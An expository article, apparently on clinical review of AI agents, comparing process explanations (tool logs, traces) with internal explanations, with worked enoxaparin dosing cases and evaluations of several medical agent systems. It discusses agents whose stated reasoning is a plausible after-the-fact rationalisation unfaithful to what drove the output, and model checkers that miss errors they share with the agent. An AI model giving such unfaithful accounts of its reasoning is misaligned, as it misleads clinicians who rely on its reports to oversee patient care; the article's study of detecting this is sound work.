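# Process explanations and internal explanations of AI agents in clinical review

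## What an AI agent does and the two ways to explain it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a neural network that generates text, plans a task, calls outside tools, reads what they return and decides on the next step. Research groups have built agents that summarise radiology reports, screen for psychiatric disorders and help classify patients with suspected Alzheimer's disease. In clinical review, a clinician examines an agent's output and must accept, change or reject it for a particular patient. The quality of the review depends partly on what the clinician can find out about how the agent produced the output.

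Developers can explain an agent's output in two ways. A process explanation describes the subtasks the agent carried out to produce the output, their order, and the tools, evidence and checks it used. An internal explanation describes what inside the model caused the output, in terms of the influence of its inputs, its internal representations or its circuits (groups of connected components that carry out a computation). For a dosing recommendation, the process explanation might list the laboratory values the agent looked up and the calculator it ran. The internal explanation would have to identify what caused the model to recommend that dose rather than another.

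### The agent loop and its record

*Agentic artificial intelligence in medicine and biomedical research* (Kantor, 2026) defines the parts of an AI agent for clinicians. The model is the neural network with its parameters, the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop, assembles the text the model will read, executes tool calls, enforces permissions and keeps the log. The model does all the reasoning but can act only through the harness. An agent is the model and harness together, equipped with tools and given a goal. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes an agent from the language model it uses as its reasoning engine.

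Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks an agent whether a patient on the blood thinner enoxaparin is getting the right dose. The model writes a short plan to find the patient's weight and kidney function, then check the dosing guidance. It issues a tool call, which is a request to outside software with the arguments filled in. This one searches the patient record for the latest creatinine result. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. The model reads the result and calls a calculator, which returns a creatinine clearance of 24 millilitres per minute. After reading this value, the model retrieves the dosing guidance, which gives a lower dose for clearances under 30. The model could now look for something else, such as a recent bleed, but it stops and recommends the lower dose.

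*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses symbols to distinguish an ordinary predictive model from an agent. The model computes y = f(x), one output for one input, and an explanation of it concerns that single step. An agent's run is a trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T), where s is the agent's state at each step (its memory, plan and what it has retrieved so far), a is the action it takes and o is the observation it gets back. Whether the run succeeded depends on the whole sequence. A trace is the stored record of one run's actions, tool inputs and outputs, intermediate text and final answer.

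The trace is good evidence of what happened. If the log contains a creatinine search and its result, then barring a logging fault the search took place, and the pharmacist can check the number against the chart. But the log does not record why the model produced action a in state s. After the calculator returned its result, the network used its parameters to compute the next tool call from its input, and that call requested dosing guidance rather than the patient's bleeding history. Users cannot see the parameters of closed models, and although they can download those of open models, nobody can understand them by reading them.

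Most traces also contain the model's stated reasoning, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text it writes on the way to an answer. This text looks like the missing reason. Many recent models write it between special markers before they answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) treats an output as a reasoning text R, divided into sentences R₁ to Rₙ, followed by an answer A. This format does not guarantee that A depends on R. Chaduvula and colleagues describe such text as self-reported and say it can diverge from what drove the behaviour. They want developers to compare it with the interaction log to find mismatches between "said" and "done".

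The trace therefore mixes statements that a reviewer can check fully against the log with statements that can be checked only in part. If the agent writes that it checked for drug interactions and the log holds no such call, a reviewer can catch the discrepancy. If it writes that the low clearance decided the dose, a reviewer can confirm from the log that the clearance was available to the agent, but not that it affected the decision.

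Kantor notes that an agent's output may rest on dozens, hundreds or thousands of separate model calls, whose content the user often never sees. Even when all of it is visible, a raw trace that long explains very little until someone selects the relevant parts.

### "Process-explainable first"

Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), a group based mostly at the Mayo Clinic, drew the distinction between process and internal explanations in the form that matters for medicine. For *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they searched four databases for healthcare agents with explicit explanation mechanisms, and nine systems qualified. From these, they concluded that such agents appear to be "process-explainable first", meaning that clinicians can inspect which component performed which subtask, in what order and with which tools, even when the model's parameters remain opaque.

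The review cautions against assuming that these visible reasoning steps are causally faithful, because they may be plausible or after-the-fact rationalisations rather than the mechanism behind the output. It also warns that a readable trace can contain a convincing but incorrect narrative, a citation only weakly linked to the claim, or a gap between what a tool returned and what the final recommendation used.

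"First" in their phrase is a cautious description of what developers had built by late 2025, when the search ended. The review included only systems whose developers had reported an explanation feature, which tilts the sample towards systems that already advertised one. Collaco and colleagues also recommend combining process explanation with model-level explanation wherever an agent contains a component that allows it, so they do not treat process explanation as enough on its own.

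### Two senses of "internal"

That recommendation depends on what counts as model-level, and here clinical researchers and interpretability researchers use the same words for different things.

In clinical papers, an internal explanation is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, the best-known method, measures how much a prediction changes when one input is added to a subset of the others, and averages that change over the possible subsets. Collaco and colleagues sorted explanations into process-level and mechanistic, and gave feature attribution as an example of mechanistic. One of their cases, the Alzheimer's system ADAM-1, has the usual design. A conventional predictive model uses structured clinical and microbiome data, SHAP scores that model's inputs, and language-model agents write the accompanying narrative. The scores apply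 only to the predictive model and do not explain what happened inside the language model.

Interpretability researchers would not call an account of an agent's loop mechanistic. Mechanistic interpretability tries to identify representations and computations inside a neural network and to test them by intervention. Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the network, is an example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes mechanistic interpretability from input attribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps; a statistical correlation is not enough. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), sets out the other conditions: the explanation must refer to real entities within the model, yield testable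 predictions and concern the network itself, not the sampling method or other properties of the surrounding system. Even a perfect account of an agent's loop fails the last condition because it describes the system around the network.

Even specialists have used the word "mechanistic" inconsistently. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, identify four uses: a narrow technical one that requires a causal claim, a broader technical one that covers any study of a model's internals, a cultural one that refers to a particular research movement, and a loose one that covers the whole field of interpretability. SHAP in its general form uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it does not meet even the broader technical definition. The clinical usage fits only the loosest of the four.

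The term "feature" is also ambiguous. To a clinician reading a SHAP chart, a feature is an input variable such as age or a laboratory value. In mechanistic work, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains, it is a unit inside the model that researchers can intervene on, and they disagree about whether that unit is a neuron, a direction in the network's activation space or a node in a circuit.

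The two kinds of explanation also fail in different cases when applied to an agent. Zhu and colleagues object that SHAP assumes one can evaluate all 2ⁿ subsets of n parts. An agent's parts form a chain, and without the component that reads the input, the planner has nothing to plan with, so most subsets have no meaningful score. This is a good argument against using SHAP to divide credit among an agent's components, but it doesn't apply to using SHAP on a risk model that the agent calls as a tool, which is how the clinical systems use it.

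Mechanistic methods explain behaviour at a single inference step, as Chaduvula and colleagues point out, but an agent takes many steps. They also produce a lot of detail. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, counts mechanistic interpretability as a successful case of exact causal discovery on a model's computation graph, but concedes that people cannot follow billions of low-level nodes unless the nodes are grouped into larger units.

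### Faithful or plausible, local or global

Both process and internal explanations can be faithful or plausible. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

The enoxaparin case shows how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The agent recommends the lower dose and writes that it did so because the creatinine clearance is 24. That explanation is faithful if the clearance did drive the recommendation, so that a value of 90 would have led to the full dose. But suppose the agent copied the lower dose from last week's discharge letter, also in the record, and would have done so at any clearance. The same explanation would still be plausible and cite a correct number, but it would be false as an account of the recommendation. This patient would not be harmed, but a patient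 whose kidneys had recovered since their discharge letter would be undertreated, because the agent would again recommend the lower dose.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which set out the definitions of plausibility and faithfulness for language technology, warns against conflating the two. It suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. Its example is a system with a separate text generator that learns to explain decisions by imitating explanations written by people. This training rewards text that sounds like a human reason but does not tie that text to the decision. Language models are built somewhat differently, but they also learn from enormous amounts of human explanation, so fluency alone is weak evidence of faithfulness.

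Explanations also differ in range. A local explanation covers one case, and a global one covers behaviour across cases. ADAM-1 offers both, with a written rationale for the individual patient and a summary of which variables mattered most across the whole study population. Most of the systems that Collaco and colleagues reviewed gave only local explanations, and they worry that these alone may hide systematic failures. For example, an agent that cannot read laboratory results stored as scanned documents might still produce a coherent explanation every time, citing whatever results it did find. A reviewer looking at one patient would see nothing wrong, and would detect the problem only by comparing a few hundred cases.

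A pattern across many runs does not explain what happened in a single run. Chaduvula and colleagues labelled the runs of an airline customer-service agent for various kinds of error, trained a simple model to predict success from the labels, and applied SHAP to it. They got a sensible ranking of which errors mattered most to the predicted outcome across runs, but they could not use it to find where a given run had gone wrong.

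### MYCIN and the limits of a trace

Medical computing has had a version of this dispute before. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised physicians on infections and antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules that its builders had drawn from experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program explained itself. When it asked whether an infection was hospital-acquired, the physician could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions already established (a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism) and the one still open. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion, or a reminder that the physician had supplied the fact. These answers were process explanations in nearly the present sense, drawn from a "history tree" that recorded every goal the program had pursued, every rule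 it had tried and, where a rule failed, the reason.

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, found gaps in MYCIN's explanations when he tried to teach medical students from its rules. One rule barred tetracycline for patients under eight. The program could display the rule and show that it had applied it, but nobody had entered the reason, which is that the drug is deposited in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN also tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had typed them in. A physician who wondered why it asked about alcoholism before steroids would find no clinical strategy behind the order.

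Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, made the same objection about a program for dosing digitalis, a heart drug with a narrow margin between benefit and poisoning. The program could report that it multiplied the dose by 0.75 when serum calcium was above 10, but not that high calcium makes parts of the heart more likely to fire on their own, which digitalis aggravates. The programmer needed that knowledge to write the code, but the code could run without it. When Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program in 1979, one of them asked why it recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout had to explain himself that the patient was due for surgery, which can raise sensitivity to the drug.

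Both men were asking for something that clinicians do not always supply. Clancey noticed that physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed when asked. He later lowered his own expectations too. In his retrospective *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that he and his colleagues had once thought of a rule's justification as objective documentation of why the rule was correct. He now called it a design rationale composed after the fact, which was useful for interpreting and improving the rule but did not prove it correct.

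Part of this also applies to language models. A trace showing that the agent retrieved a guideline and applied a dose reduction does not establish that the reduction is right for this patient, any more than the history tree did. But an agent can now retrieve the guideline passage and show it to the reviewer, and a language model can supply the sentence about teeth and bone that MYCIN could not produce.

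When MYCIN displayed a rule to explain itself, users could be sure that it was the rule that had run. Swartout listed this consistency between explanation and code among the advantages of generating explanations directly from the program. He contrasted such explanations with "canned text", which a programmer writes separately and stores alongside the code. Either can then change without the other, so nobody can be sure that they match. An AI agent's tool log is still guaranteed to match what ran, because the harness records the calls it executes. The agent's stated reasoning has no such guarantee and is closer to canned text, except that the model writes it anew each time and fits it to the case. MYCIN's explanations were faithful but gave little justification, and although a language model readily supplies justifications, they may not be faithful.

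Swartout had a second program write the dosing program from medical principles and keep a record of each choice, so that a physician could ask for the reason behind any line. This solution is not available for neural networks either, because training leaves no such record. Anyone who wants the reasons has to recover them from the finished network.

### Three positions on what to rely on

Supporters of process explanations argue that a clinician can check an agent's steps, sources and calculations against the patient's chart, and that a recommendation that passes this check needs no account of the network behind it. Supporters of internal explanations argue that the steps can look sound even when something else produced the answer, so high-stakes use requires evidence from inside the model. Others would rely on neither type of explanation. They think clinicians should trust an agent to the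 extent that trials and continued monitoring show its recommendations are accurate and safe for patients like theirs.

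## The case for reviewing the process

How well a clinician can check an agent's steps depends on what the trace contains and how much of it the product shows.

### What a trace contains

The table lists what a trace can hold and separates what the software logged from what the model wrote.

| Entry | Origin | What a reviewer can establish from it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call with its arguments | Software logs the call; the model chose the arguments | The agent made this call with these values |
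| Result of a tool call | Software | The value the agent received, to compare with the chart |
| Retrieved passage | Software | Whether the source supports the claim that cites it |
| Output of each role in a multi-agent system | Software logs which role produced it; the model wrote the content | Where a statement first entered the run |
| Check by fixed rules, such as a range check | Software | Whether the value passed |
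| Check by a model of its own or another model's work | Software logs that it ran; the model wrote the verdict | That a check took place, but not how good it was |
| Stated reasoning and confidence | The model's report about itself | Whether it agrees with the log, but not whether it caused the answer |

A tool call needs careful reading because the model supplies its inputs. The log proves that the agent ran a calculator with a weight of 70 kg, but the call does not show where the 70 came from. Collaco and colleagues therefore want agents to log intermediate states and what each depended on, keep tool outputs unaltered, and link every citation to the specific passage retrieved. A reviewer can then trace the 70 to a dated entry in the record or discover that it has no source.

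Developers decide how much of an agent's process a reviewer can check. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* describes an agent for patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, that gives a reviewer plenty to check. Before it retrieves anything, it writes an ordered plan of tool use with explicit stopping conditions. It then keeps a running list of the evidence it has and the information still missing. Fixed calculators, not the language model, apply the rules for staging the disease and deciding eligibility, and the answer cites its sources inline.

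*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* describes a simpler design for models that run on a hospital's own computers. Its agent can request laboratory values, radiology reports, microbiology results and examination findings, and receives each as text. The developers removed the separate planning tool to save space in the model's limited input, so the agent plans implicitly as it goes and a reviewer has no written plan to inspect. At the end of a run, the agent submits a diagnosis and a "structured reasoning trace", which contains its stated reasoning rather than a log of the run.

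Some entries record the agent's checks on itself, such as identifying missing data, inconsistencies and recommendations too unreliable to pass on without a clinician's review. Dinc and Ardic call this reflection in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026). They argue that developers should log these outputs and tie them to a fixed update policy, because if an agent adapts itself without notice, it is hard to reproduce its behavior or hold anyone accountable for it.

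### What products show

A hospital can review only the part of the trace that its product discloses. HealthVerity eXOs, a commercial agent that answers population-health questions from insurance claims, discloses a great deal. *Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research, Population Health Management Analyses* (Frisch, Fronstin and Zema, 2026) reports that the platform asks users to approve its reading of the question and its plans for data extraction, statistics and output, and gives them all the source code it wrote.

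General-purpose assistants have tended to show less of the model's own text. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it withheld the raw chain of thought and gave users a model-written summary. Anthropic introduced summaries of lengthy reasoning with its Claude 4 models in May 2025. Such a summary is a model's description of what another model wrote about its own reasoning, and it may leave out a sentence where the agent expressed doubt about using a patient's old weight.

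This loss is tolerable for process review if the product still shows the tool calls and their results in full, since those are the entries a reviewer can check. If the product showed only the summary, the reviewer would have only a condensed version of the least checkable part of the trace.

### A dosing error that the trace exposes

The following case is constructed. A woman of 80 is in hospital with pneumonia, and her doctor wants to give her enoxaparin to prevent clots. She weighed 50 kg on admission, and her creatinine is 1.2 mg/dL. The guidance that the agent retrieves sets the preventive dose at 40 mg once a day, or 30 mg if the creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. The agent estimates the clearance with the Cockcroft-Gault formula:

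clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), multiplied by 0.85 for women

Its trace reads as follows.

1. Record search, "weight". Result: 70 kg, outpatient clinic, 14 months ago.
2. Record search, "creatinine". Result: 1.2 mg/dL, this morning.
3. Calculator, with age 80, female, weight 70 kg, creatinine 1.2 mg/dL. Result: 41 mL/min.
4. Guidance search, "enoxaparin kidney function". Result: the dosing passage, with its threshold of 30.
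5. Recommendation: 40 mg once a day, because kidney function is sufficient for the standard dose.

The recommendation alone does not reveal the problem. The preventive dose does not vary with weight, so 40 mg looks the same whether the agent took the patient's weight to be 50 kg or 70 kg. The stated reason does not reveal the problem either, because it accurately describes the calculation.

A pharmacist who opens the trace sees a weight from 14 months ago in the first entry and the same weight in the calculator call. The weight in the nursing chart is 50 kg. With that weight, the formula gives 60 × 50 ÷ 86.4 × 0.85, or about 29.5 mL/min, and the guidance calls for the lower dose.

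The pharmacist can also see that the corrected clearance is very close to the threshold. A creatinine reported as 1.2 could have been anything from 1.15 to 1.25 before rounding, which puts the clearance between about 28 and 31. The choice of dose therefore requires clinical judgement, which the agent's answer of 41 had obscured because it was well above the threshold.

The trace also shows what to repair. If the agent searches clinic letters but not nursing charts, it will use old weights for other patients too, and the hospital can correct this for all of them by fixing the search.

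### A fault that it would not expose

Suppose the same woman's referral letter mentions her "longstanding leg swelling". A note from this admission records that her left calf is now three centimetres bigger around than her right, which can be a sign that a clot has already formed. The agent retrieves both documents, writes that the difference between the calves is probably part of the chronic swelling, and recommends the preventive dose. If the letter had left out the word "longstanding", the agent would have recommended a scan.

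In this trace, the searches were sensible, the results match the chart, and the stated reasoning includes the contrary finding and a reason for discounting it. But a single word from the referral decided the outcome, and a log of one run cannot show this. To find out, someone would have to delete the word, run the agent again and see whether the recommendation changed.

Language models make errors of this type. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of how researchers study reasoning in medical language models, reports that clinicians examined answers from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, to questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Among other failures, they found that the model anchored on initial symptoms and disregarded findings that contradicted them. They could see the anchoring because the model's text did not address the contrary evidence. Anchoring is harder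 to detect when the text discusses that evidence and dismisses it. Experiments on stated reasoning are needed to test whether such text reports what produced the answer.

The trace is still useful to the reviewer of the calf case because it includes both documents. A doctor who looks at the measurements may order a scan without learning why the agent did not suggest one. But the reviewer also reads the referral letter, and the word "longstanding" may have the same effect on a tired doctor as on the model.

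### The argument for process review

The argument begins by separating what justifies a recommendation from what caused it. Once the pharmacist has confirmed the weight, the creatinine, the arithmetic and the guidance, the dose follows from them. It would still follow if the network had reached it in some strange way or a colleague had guessed it. The pharmacist is responsible for whether this patient should get this dose, and every fact relevant to that question is in the chart and the literature, outside the model. On this view, the pharmacist does not need an account of the network's internals.

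Clinicians already review each other's work by looking at the process. A consultant reviewing a junior doctor's plan reads the notes, checks the results and asks which guideline applies, without needing to know what happened in the junior doctor's brain. Grammenos, Vrahatis and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents in Alzheimer's disease management* that clinicians similarly need an AI agent's explanation to refer to the key clinical features, the supporting evidence and the plausible alternatives, but do not need to follow each computational step. They say that demanding more would hold AI to an unattainable standard of mathematical clarity that people in medicine have never had to meet.

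Process review is also practical because whoever runs the harness already has the trace, so the model's vendor does not have to share its parameters or provide interpretability staff. If a hospital replaces the language model in its dosing agent, process review still works, because the pharmacist will still be looking at a weight, a creatinine result and a calculator call.

The study by Frisch and colleagues shows people using process review to change an agent's work. They asked HealthVerity eXOs how common six conditions were in a database of 59 million Americans, with the same wording for each condition. At the approval steps they made eight changes:

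- For bladder cancer and Huntington disease, the agent proposed to allow a gap of 45 days in a person's insurance cover, and the researchers shortened it to 30.
- For bladder cancer it had taken its diagnosis codes from a published study, and the researchers removed two groups of codes on a clinical expert's advice.
- For Parkinson disease they removed a code for parkinsonism, which a patient can have without the disease.
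- For two lifelong conditions, the agent had not carried patients forward from one year's count to the next.
- For two conditions, it had read the question as asking for rates by age and by sex separately, when the researchers wanted the sexes compared within each age group.

A reader of the final table would have noticed the missing breakdown by age and sex. The other six changes involved choices that are hard to detect in a table of rates, and the researchers caught them because the platform displayed its plans before acting on them. However, Frisch and colleagues say that most of the agent's proposals were scientifically acceptable and that they changed them to keep the six analyses consistent, so not all eight changes corrected errors.

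The researchers also gave the agent's code to an independent programmer who knew the database but did not know that an AI had written the code. The programmer reviewed it and repeated the analyses by traditional methods, and the rates differed by between −1.0 and +0.1. This demanding form of process review succeeded in a research project, where the same analysis can be run twice and an expert has time to read the code. A pharmacist with forty prescriptions to approve cannot do the same for each one.

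The argument is strongest when verifying the steps settles the answer, as in a dose calculation. It is weaker for a diagnosis, because two competent doctors can agree on every finding and still disagree about the disease. A reviewer can therefore confirm all the agent's evidence and still not know how much weight each item deserves. Grammenos and colleagues note doubts about whether clinical reasoning can be divided into discrete stages. To the extent that it can't, a list of stages will omit part of what a reviewer would want to examine.

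### What developers have built

Medical agents so far offer many process explanations, but there is little evidence about how clinicians use them. Collaco and colleagues reviewed nine systems, drawn from a search that returned 1,102 records. They read 72 of these in full, rejecting 27 because the system was not really an agent and another 17 because its explanation feature was missing or unclear.

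All nine systems give explanations in text, usually as step-by-step reasoning or as the labelled outputs of different roles. Eight also include references to retrieved material such as guidelines, research papers, similar past reports or database entries. The exception is ArgMed-Agents, which lists competing treatment decisions with the arguments for and against each. Only two, ADAM-1 and the chest X-ray reader CBM-RAG, are hybrids that add a feature-based explanation.

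Five of the nine systems were proofs of concept, and developers had tested the other four on existing data. None of the developers reported prospective clinical deployment or clearly explained how a clinician would supervise the agent, validate its work or step in. This is a strange omission for systems whose main selling point is that people can inspect them. The developers claimed gains in transparency and trust, which Collaco and colleagues reported without verifying.

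DSM5AgentFlow, one of the nine, screens for psychiatric disorders. A therapist agent interviews a client agent, and a diagnostician agent then retrieves passages from the DSM-5, the standard American manual of psychiatric diagnosis. The diagnostician writes a rationale that links the client's answers to the manual's criteria and tags the evidence for each link. A psychiatrist could check whether the tagged evidence meets each criterion. The system's F1 score, which combines the share of its diagnoses that were right with the share of true cases it found, was as high as 77%. However, the client was simulated, and nobody had formally tested whether the written rationale matched what produced the diagnosis.

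### ReasonAgent, stage by stage

ReasonAgent, an eye-care system not covered by the review, is a fuller example of how dividing a system into stages helps a reviewer. Zhuang, Fang and colleagues built it from three modules at Shenzhen Eye Hospital (*Multimodal reasoning agent for enhanced ophthalmic decision-making*, 2025).

- OpenAI's GPT-4o looks at the patient's retinal scans and other images and describes the abnormalities in words.
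- A retrieval module searches a standard ophthalmology textbook and recent American and Chinese guidelines for relevant diagnostic criteria.
- DeepSeek-R1 receives the image description, the retrieved passages and the clinical history, and writes out its reasoning, a preliminary diagnosis and a treatment plan with citations.

The second language model, DeepSeek-R1, works from GPT-4o's description of the images. If GPT-4o describes a haemorrhage that isn't there, which Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge as a risk with such models, DeepSeek-R1 may reason correctly from that description and still diagnose the wrong disease. An ophthalmologist who saw the description could compare it with the scan and find the mistake, rather than having to guess what went wrong from the diagnosis alone.

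Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on 30 real cases. Seven senior doctors rated the diagnoses and treatment plans of ReasonAgent, GPT-4o alone and three trainee ophthalmologists, without knowing who or what had produced them. ReasonAgent's diagnoses were about as good as the trainees', and its treatment plans were better. For the three rare diseases, 38% of the ratings of its diagnoses were poor, compared with 90% for GPT-4o alone, though with so few cases this is only suggestive. The doctors rated only the final answers, so the study did not test whether the intermediate outputs would have helped a doctor catch the poor ones.

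### DeepRare and its references

Physicians assessed the visible reasoning of DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases. According to *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), the system uses more than 40 specialised tools and accepts free text, standardised lists of a patient's signs, and genetic results. It returns a ranked list of diagnoses, with reasoning linked to medical evidence. The abstract reports that experts reached "95.4% agreement on its reasoning chains" and concludes that this confirms the chains are valid and traceable.

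The 95.4% seems to measure only the accuracy of DeepRare's references, which is how *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes it. That paper presents a different rare-disease system and compares it with DeepRare. Ten specialists assessed DeepRare's references in 180 cases randomly sampled from eight datasets, and three rated each case. Accurate references are useful because language models can invent citations, and a reviewer who cannot trust the citations has to look everything up. But a system can cite accurate references and still make a poor inference. When DeepRare worked from standardised lists of signs, it put the correct disease first in 57% of cases on average, so its references were presumably often accurate even when its leading diagnosis was wrong.

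The 95.4% figure is good evidence that a developer can build a medical agent whose citations hold up when specialists check them. It does not show that the specialists would have caught the wrong diagnoses by reading the reasoning, let alone that the reasoning produced the diagnoses.

### Turning a trace into a report

Few clinicians will read a raw trace of several hundred entries. A language model can summarise it, but the summary may misdescribe the run. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for limiting such errors. The method produces a structured report on every step of the run, then a short narrative based on that report.

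The method first breaks the user's goal into requirements, each small enough to verify independently. In the enoxaparin case these might be the patient's current weight, her latest creatinine, her clearance and the dose for that clearance. For each requirement r at each step t, the report records whether three things are open or satisfied:

- The agent's commitment, β, is satisfied if the agent acts as though the requirement is settled. The method infers this from what the agent does next, β_t(r) = f(a_{t+1}, r), where a_{t+1} is the following action. If the agent runs the clearance calculator, it is treating the weight as settled, whatever its text says.
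- Internal evidence, ε_int, comes from what the agent itself has written, including its reflections and the arguments it passes to tools.
- External evidence, ε_ext, comes from what tools and the environment return.

A language model proposes these values and must cite the specific trace entry that supports each one. Ordinary software then discards any proposal whose citation points to no entry or to the wrong kind of entry. An optional check tests whether the cited entry establishes the requirement. Software also assigns the final label, using a fixed rule based on which of the three values are satisfied. The table shows how the eight possible labels apply to the requirement "find the patient's current weight".

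| Acts as if settled | Internal evidence | External evidence | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded | A search returns today's weight, and the agent notes it and calculates with it |
| Yes | Yes | No | Self-grounded | The agent writes down a weight that no search returned, and calculates with it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded | A search returns the weight, and the agent moves on without restating it |
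| No | No | No | Genuine gap | Nobody has found a weight, and the agent is still looking |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded | The agent recommends a dose, and no weight appears anywhere in the trace |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence | The agent has noted the weight but carries on as if it had not |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence | A search has returned the weight, but the agent asks for it again |
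| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition | The agent has both a search result and its own note, and still treats the weight as unknown |

Vineis and colleagues count the first four as matches between behaviour and evidence, and the last four as mismatches. The narrative may include only what is in the structured report, and it must include any mismatch.

This scheme may miss the outdated weight. If the requirement is only "find the patient's weight", the search result of 70 kg satisfies it and the label is "fully grounded". If the requirement specifies "current weight" and the optional check is on, a 14-month-old entry should not satisfy it. But if the agent has also written that 70 kg is her current weight, the method may accept that sentence as internal evidence and label the requirement "self-grounded", which counts as a match. This is reasonable for open-ended questions, since a model may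 legitimately supply facts it did not look up. A hospital, though, would want every self-grounded fact about a patient flagged, because a language model's only legitimate sources for someone's weight are the record and the user.

Vineis and colleagues say they do not assess whether the agent's final answer is correct. They use "faithful" to mean faithful to the trace rather than to the model, so an agent that anchored on "longstanding" could receive a report that is faithful in this sense.

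### How well the reports matched the traces

The evaluation used 548 traces. Three agents each answered 116 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and two of them also answered 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. None of the tasks were clinical. For comparison, the researchers gave the same language model the same traces and report format and asked it to fill in the whole report in one go.

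For 32 of the traces, a human annotator built a reference report directly from the log. The score for a generated report was the share of the reference's entries that it got right:

fidelity = Σ_t (requirements matched at step t) ÷ Σ_t (requirements in the reference at step t)

An entry with the right status but the wrong supporting evidence counted as an error. The full method scored 0.816 on average and the single-prompt version 0.061, with 74% of the single-prompt reports scoring zero. Some of that gap reflects the all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a mostly correct entry, although the same rule applied to the full method.

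Fidelity also varied with the agent. It was 0.904 and 0.842 for the two agents that the researchers had built, whose traces contained explicit tool calls, and 0.644 for the third, whose published traces consist mainly of its own reasoning. The last figure is based on only eight traces, but it is what one would expect if a log of events is easier to reconstruct than a model's commentary on them.

People also rated the narratives, and judged 97% of those from the full method to be good explanations overall, compared with 31% of those the model wrote directly from the trace. They found 73% of the direct summaries reasonably complete but rejected 46% as unfaithful to the trace. A clinician who saw only a direct summary would feel well informed but couldn't tell whether it was faithful.

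### When the checker is another model

One objection to this method, and to automated review in general, is that the language model reading the trace may share the agent's errors and approve them if it was trained on much the same text as the agent.

Several systems reviewed by Collaco and colleagues depend on such checks. ENTAgents, which answers ear, nose and throat questions, passes each draft to a revising agent and then to a supervising one. CASSIA, which identifies cell types, pairs an annotator with a validator. The developers report better accuracy than simpler baselines, by 11.3% for ENTAgents, so the checks probably catch some mistakes, but these results don't show which mistakes they miss.

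Some evidence supports this worry. *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients* compared ChatGPT and DeepSeek on children with disorders of bone growth and found exceptionally high agreement between the two models. When they did disagree, neither was consistently better. The paper attributes the agreement to overlapping training material and suggests that adding a second model may bring little benefit unless developers deliberately make it different.

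An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. The share of cases that end in an undetected error is the chance that the agent errs multiplied by the chance that the checker misses the error. If an agent makes 100 errors and a checker misses 20% of them at random, 20 go undetected. But if 40 of the 100 come from a gap in knowledge that the agent and the checker share, the checker misses all 40. It still misses 20% of the other 60, so 52 errors go undetected, more than twice as many as before.

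The best reply is to give the checker work that does not depend on what the two models have in common. A second model asked whether 40 mg of enoxaparin sounds right for a woman of 80 relies on the same medical training data as the agent. It does not need that data to find the date of the weight in the first entry of the trace, a task that software can do without any model. A program, which cannot inherit a language model's misconceptions about kidneys, can also recompute the clearance, compare the calculator's inputs with the chart, and reject any weight older than a set number of days.

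The experiment by Vineis and colleagues supports this reply. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ran two of the three agents, filled in both versions of the structured report and wrote the narratives, so the explanations had very little independence from the agents they described. Changing the procedure without changing the model still took the reports from nearly useless to mostly accurate. The new procedure required the model to work in small steps and point to its evidence, and it used software to reject unsupported claims. But the test measured how accurately the model described a trace, not whether it would notice a clinical mistake that it was itself inclined to make.

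A separate language model also graded the narratives in the same study. It did well when it could compare them with the structured report, identifying 14 of the 16 that people had judged unfaithful to the trace. But it was lenient when judging whether a narrative was a good explanation overall, and caught only 11 of the 33 that people had marked down.

Hospitals can also estimate P(miss | error) directly for each type of error. They can plant errors in test records, such as an old weight, a duplicated prescription or a result from another patient, and count how many the checker flags. They can then send the types of error it tends to miss to a pharmacist.

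Omissions are the hardest errors for any of these checks to catch. As tested, the method of Vineis and colleagues sets its requirements at the start, using only the user's goal. If neither model includes a requirement to check for a recent bleed, the searches won't cover it, and every label in the report will still be a match. Someone who knows the patient has to notice the omission.

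## The case for explaining the model's internals

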